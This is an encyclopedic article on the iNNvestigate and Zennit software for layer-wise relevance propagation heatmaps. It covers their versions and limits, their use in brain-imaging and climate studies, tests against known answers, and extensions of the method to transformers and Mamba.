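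Alber's comparisons gave mixed results. A network that was more than 99% accurate on handwritten digits mistook a 3 for a 2. Several methods agreed that the top stroke counted towards a 2 and that a stroke on the left counted against a 3. Alber still calls this reading a presumption, because it assumes that the heatmaps are meaningful. The methods disagreed much more on photographs. When VGG16 wrongly labelled one picture a pinwheel, Alber found the heatmaps hard to interpret.

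Alber computed LRP heatmaps for ImageNet's validation photographs and measured how much relevance fell inside the box around each labelled object. "Basketball" had the lowest share of any class. The network seemed to recognise the sports scene rather than the ball, and when a basketball was photographed without such a scene, it labelled the ball a ping-pong ball. The network correctly classified some of the photographs with little relevance on the ball, so a list of its errors would not have included them.

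In the library's paper, Alber and colleagues write "analyze" instead of "explain" or "interpret" because the methods have different aims and assumptions, and to avoid overstating what each method does. Alber's chapter from the same year, however, uses "explanation methods" throughout. The README refers users to the original papers for the concepts behind the methods, which the library is not meant to teach.

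This is honest, but it leaves beginners with the same problem the toolbox did. The documentation for the first series of releases lists more than fifteen ready-made LRP analyzers, with little advice on choosing among them. Four are helpful presets for convolutional networks. None of the analyzers is for LRP-γ, the rule that Montavon's tutorial uses in the lower layers of VGG-16.

### Limits and later versions

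iNNvestigate only works with Keras networks. Keras could run on several underlying frameworks at the time, but the library supported only TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework. GitHub's *Issues* page shows that a proposal to support PyTorch, opened in August 2020 and labelled "maybe", was still open in 2024.

In 2019 Alber wrote that most backward-pass methods still had trouble with LSTMs, which process sequences step by step, and attention layers, which are central to modern language models. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations, can be treated as a separate layer or as part of the convolution before it, and Alber did not know how much this choice affects the heatmap.

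Planning for the move to TensorFlow 2 began in 2020, and iNNvestigate 2.0.0 came out in 2022. GitHub's Releases page credits the changes to Adrian Hill, who was not an author of the paper but has made 216 commits, almost as many as Lapuschkin. Hill added tests to check that the new version gave the same results as the old one.

According to iNNvestigate's changelog, the new version also removed DeepLIFT altogether and "temporarily" removed PatternNet and PatternAttribution, but no later release has restored them. Users also have to turn off eager execution, TensorFlow 2's default mode, in which each operation runs immediately. This affects the whole program, so it can interfere with a user's other code.

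Version 2.1.2, released on 12 October 2023, supports TensorFlow 2.6 to 2.14. It was still the latest release in early 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate*. The last repository change ecosyste.ms recorded was in April 2025. The project was not formally archived, but an automated check gave it zero for maintenance in August 2025, and it had 61 open issues that September.

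The library remains free to install under the BSD licence, and SignXAI, another explanation package, includes a copy of its analyzer code. iNNvestigate itself offers PatternNet and PatternAttribution only in releases before 2.0. Alber and colleagues tested the March 2019 release with Python 3.6 and TensorFlow 1.12, and it requires exactly Keras 2.2.4.

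## Use in applied research and newer software, 2019 to 2026

A methods section that names a program is better evidence of who used the software than citation or download counts. Some researchers cite the 2019 overview chapter for a formula but run other code, and others cite a paper only to mention that LRP exists. Download counts include automated tests and repeat installations. Two brain-imaging studies name iNNvestigate, while other researchers wrote their own LRP code, in at least one case basing it on the overview chapter.

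### Brain scans and iNNvestigate

Multiple sclerosis leaves lesions in the brain's white matter that doctors look for on MRI scans. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network would find these lesions without being given information about them. The researchers, most of them at Charité, used scans of 76 patients and 71 healthy people, and a network with four three-dimensional convolutional layers.

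With these scans alone, the network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on patients and healthy people) of 71%. Training it first on 921 scans from an Alzheimer's study raised this to 87%. A much simpler classifier that used only the total volume of each person's lesions reached 88%.

Eitel and colleagues computed the heatmaps with iNNvestigate, using LRP-ε. Lesions covered only 0.41% of the training data, but in patients they received 9.7% of the positive relevance. The network therefore relied on them far more than their size would suggest, although most of the positive relevance lay elsewhere. Lesions beside the rear of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, counted towards the diagnosis, while many others contributed nothing or counted against it.

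The researchers then digitally filled in the lesions and retrained the network. Balanced accuracy fell to 70%, and relevance moved towards the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. This suggests that the scans contain signs of the disease other than the lesions.

Eitel and colleagues considered their heatmaps robust because multiplying each input by its gradient gave very similar ones. This is weak confirmation because the two methods are closely related and likely to share errors. In ReLU networks, multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result as LRP-0. Eitel's network used a slightly different activation function, so the match wasn't guaranteed.

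In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2021), a study led from Rostock, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues trained a network on 663 scans to detect Alzheimer's disease and tested it on 1,655 people from three other groups. The network separated people with dementia from healthy people well, with an AUC of at least 0.91. AUC is the chance that a network gives a random patient a higher score than a random healthy person. For people with mild cognitive impairment, an earlier stage, the AUC was about 0.74.

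Dyrba and colleagues used iNNvestigate 1.0.9 to apply the αβ-rule with α = 1 in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the fully connected layers. To check the heatmaps, they compared the relevance assigned to the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, with its volume. Smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance, with a correlation of −0.87.

That figure comes from one network. Ten others, each trained on a different 90% of the same scans, gave correlations from −0.88 to −0.44, with a median of −0.84, although they recognised dementia almost equally well. The heatmap a doctor sees would therefore depend partly on chance effects of the network's training as well as on the patient's brain.

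The researchers also tested the network without heatmaps by halving the grey matter inside a three-centimetre cube in a healthy person's scan and moving the cube through the brain. The predicted probability of disease rose most when the cube was in regions that the heatmaps had highlighted. They published a web application that lets users switch between patients and networks and view the heatmaps slice by slice.

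*Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, a 2021 brain-imaging paper, uses the αβ-rule with β = 4, and therefore α = 5, on the grounds that this worked well in practice. In Montavon's 2018 experiment with digits, α = 3 already produced negative relevance in apparently random places. A different network may need a different setting, but it is hard to judge a setting by how its heatmap looks when the correct heatmap is unknown.

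### Climate science and tests with a known answer

Climate scientists went further in testing the rules, first applying LRP to patterns they already understood. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019) used it on maps of sea-surface temperature and found that a network relied on different parts of the Pacific for different types of El Niño.

In *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020), Barnes, Toms and colleagues trained small networks to identify the year of maps of annual temperature and rainfall, taken from climate simulations covering 1920 to 2099. To do this correctly, a network had to find signs of climate change that held across many climate models despite natural variation. Barnes and colleagues then used LRP to locate those signs on the globe.

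Barnes and colleagues had an earlier version of their network that gave the year as a number, but they changed the output to a choice among decades because LRP had been developed for classification. To keep the exact year, they split it between neighbouring decades, so 1984 became 90% "1985" and 10% "1975". They wrote that climate scientists did not yet commonly use LRP.

None of this showed whether the heatmaps were correct. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore invented a climate in which they knew the answer. They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. A separate formula turned the temperature at each point into a contribution, and the sum of the contributions was the quantity to predict:

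Y = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

If three points contribute 2, −1 and 0.5, the total is 1.5, and a correct heatmap shows each contribution at its point. The researchers trained a fully connected network until it explained more than 99% of the variation in Y, then compared its heatmaps with the true contributions.

LRP-0 did well, with an average correlation of about 0.8. The αβ-rule with α = 1 did worse. In one example it marked the whole Atlantic as positive, although its true contribution was negative. Even when the researchers ignored the signs, the rule's correlation in that example was 0.58, compared with 0.82 for LRP-0.

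The ranking changed with a convolutional network. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, drew half a million images containing circular and square frames. The network had to say which shape covered more pixels. When it answers "squares", every pixel of a square should count in favour and every pixel of a circle against. In the examples they show, the heatmaps matched this answer to very different degrees:

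| Rule | Correlation with the known answer |
|---|---|
| αβ-rule with α = 1 throughout | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, α = 1 in convolutional layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| The same mixture with the flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |

Over many images, the mixture of rules without the flat rule remained the best of the attribution methods they tested, and using α = 1 in every layer remained the worst. This test supports layer-dependent rules more strongly than Kohlbrenner's test with boxes around objects, because it checks the sign and size of the relevance as well as its location. But the same group's earlier test shows that LRP-0 alone can be good enough for a fully connected network.

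The known answer describes the task, but a network could solve it in another way, for instance by comparing outlines. Mamalakis and colleagues tried to limit this problem by training the network to over 99% accuracy, but they acknowledge that some mismatch will always remain.

They also found a fault in most LRP rules, which give no relevance to an input of zero because each input's share is its value times a weight. Under such a rule, a temperature of 0 °C can never receive relevance, while the same temperature written as 273 kelvin can. To demonstrate this, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0, and most of the LRP heatmaps showed only the frames' edges. The mixture with the flat rule was unaffected.

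A deeper network counted atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, in real climate simulations, where the correct heatmap is unknown. LRP-0 gave heatmaps too noisy to read. Mixtures of LRP rules highlighted the winds around the rivers that experts had marked, which is encouraging, but the network was right only 62% of the time.

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026), Higgs, Jones and colleagues tested explanation methods with real equations instead of an invented formula. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations long used as a simple model of chaos, and worked out from the equations what each family of methods should return. They took their LRP rules from Montavon's overview chapter and applied them directly to a network that predicts numbers, a step Barnes and colleagues had avoided.

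With LRP-ε throughout, or with LRP-γ in the second-to-last layer, the results had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient. Using α = 1 in that layer instead lowered the correlation to 0.68. Higgs and colleagues warn that rules that favour positive contributions can mislead in weather and climate, where the outcome often depends on a balance between opposing forces. They think these rules may still be suitable for finding what drives an extreme event, such as a heatwave.

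They also found that the network's explanations could differ most from the equations where its forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow in the calm parts of the system, so a network can forecast well there without having learned the dynamics. In this case, the heatmap may differ from the equations and still accurately show how the network makes its forecasts.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), an ocean study, found uncertainty similar to Dyrba's. Its network's weights were ranges of plausible values, so each draw from those ranges gave another heatmap. In many regions, the slope of the sea floor was strongly unhelpful to the prediction in the lower quarter of the heatmaps and strongly helpful in the upper quarter, which a single heatmap would not have shown.

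### Writing LRP from scratch

iNNvestigate never supported PyTorch, so PyTorch users had to find another way. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, wrote their own version to study Alzheimer's disease. They found that the heatmaps differed a great deal between patients, showed little relevance in healthy people, and often highlighted the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. They also warned that the results were sensitive to the network and to the settings of the rule.

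Their code borrows from the Berlin software. According to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Basic LRP implementation in PyTorch*, the user wraps a trained network in an object called `InnvestigateModel` and calls its `innvestigate` function. The README refers Keras users to heatmapping.org. Eitel and two co-authors also worked on the multiple sclerosis study, so the three used iNNvestigate for a Keras network and their own code for a PyTorch network in the same year.

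The blog post *Layer Wise Relevance Propagation In Pytorch* follows the overview chapter more directly. Its author wanted to know how a network recognises herbicide-resistant kochia, a weed. The images record up to 300 narrow bands of light, compared with three colours in an ordinary photograph, and a person can't easily see what separates the classes.

The post keeps the chapter's four steps and its use of automatic gradients, and changes the rest to suit the data:

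- It produces a separate heatmap for each of 18 selected bands, to show which wavelengths matter as well as which parts of the leaf.
- It shifts the input so that all values are positive and then treats the first layer like any other, which avoids the special rule for pixels.
- It uses LRP-0 in the last two layers and LRP-γ everywhere else. The value of γ is 0.25, the same as in Montavon's castle example, but the middle stage with LRP-ε is gone.

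The post recommends checking that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total. Small differences between the totals come from the biases and from the small number added to the denominator. The post attributes them partly to the way LRP-γ alters the weights, which is wrong because the formula divides by a sum that uses the same altered weights. The mistake doesn't affect the post's heatmaps, but a reader who believed it might overlook a programming error.

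Researchers also applied LRP to networks that the tutorial didn't cover. *Fact or Artifact?* (2023) adapts it to echo state networks, which process an image as a sequence and carry information from one step to the next. On maps of El Niño, some of the high-relevance spots were by-products of this design, and the paper proposes a way to remove them.

### Zennit

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) introduced Zennit, a PyTorch package that implements all the popular LRP rules, so PyTorch users no longer have to write LRP themselves. The paper later appeared in *PLOS ONE*. Its five authors work at TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI, and Montavon is not one of them. They wrote that iNNvestigate made it hard to add and combine rules, although three of them, Lapuschkin, Samek and Müller, had co-written the iNNvestigate paper. They also argued that people rarely used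 LRP to its full potential because complete implementations were lacking.

Zennit extends the gradient trick from Montavon's coding tutorial, which worked on one layer at a time. It attaches a hook to every layer that needs a rule. A hook is a small piece of code that runs whenever data pass through the layer. When the user computes the gradient of the whole network in PyTorch, each hook replaces its layer's ordinary gradient with relevance scores during the backward pass, and the result is the LRP heatmap.

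In Zennit, a composite assigns each layer a rule based on the layer's type, name or position. The ready-made composite `EpsilonGammaBox` uses LRP-ε in fully connected layers, LRP-γ in convolutional layers and the zᴮ-rule for the pixels. These settings simplify those in the castle example. A beginner can therefore start with sensible layer-dependent rules without choosing from a long list of analyzers.

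Zennit also handles batch normalization, which Alber had left as an open problem in 2019. It temporarily merges each batch normalization layer into the layer beside it, applies the rules, and restores the network. Anders and colleagues cite later work showing that this kind of preparation can measurably improve the heatmaps.

Two companion programs help users study thousands of heatmaps. CoRelAy groups similar heatmaps, and ViRelAy displays the groups in a web browser beside the original images. Heatmaps that highlight a copyright mark, for example, should form their own group, so users can find them without looking through every image. Anders and colleagues credit the programs with revealing systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet.

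Other researchers have used Zennit for concept relevance propagation, which lets relevance pass only through chosen channels. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern across an image, so the user can see where a particular pattern contributed to the answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes both this method and ordinary LRP. Anders and colleagues report a growing community of contributors to Zennit, but this doesn't show how many scientists use the package.

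### Transformers and later networks

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain steps that the older rules were not designed for. One is layer normalization, which subtracts the average from a group of numbers and divides the results by their standard deviation.

If the inputs are 3 and 1, their average is 2 and their spread is 1, so subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives 1 and −1. Doubling both inputs also doubles the spread and leaves the results unchanged. With only two inputs, the first result is 1 whenever the first input is larger, so its gradient is zero. Input times gradient therefore gives both inputs a relevance of zero, and none of the score of 1 is attributed to them. With more inputs, individual relevances can differ from zero, but they still add up to zero.

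Ali, Schnake and colleagues, including Montavon, addressed this in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) by treating the spread as a fixed number during the backward pass. In the example, the first result is then (3 − 1)/2 divided by a constant 1. The inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5, which again add up to 1.

Ali and colleagues treat attention in the same way. An attention layer forms a weighted average of information from different words, and the weights also depend on the words. They hold the weights fixed, so that relevance flows only through the information being averaged. This restores conservation and is easy to program, since PyTorch can exclude a value from the gradient with one command. The drawback is that the heatmap doesn't show why the network gave a word a high weight.

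*AttnLRP* (2024), by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues at Fraunhofer HHI, adds rules to layer-wise relevance propagation that also send relevance through the attention weights. When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each receives half the relevance. The researchers tested the method on image transformers and on language models including Llama 2 and Mixtral, and released their code as the LXT package. Montavon is not an author.

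In *MambaLRP* (2024), Jafari, Montavon and colleagues applied the same kind of repair to Mamba, a type of network that reads a text in order and keeps a running summary instead of using attention. They identified the steps where Mamba breaks conservation and changed the backward pass at each one.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) credits Montavon in its contribution statement with helping to develop the idea and the method and with editing the text. The statement lists only Ping Xiong under software.
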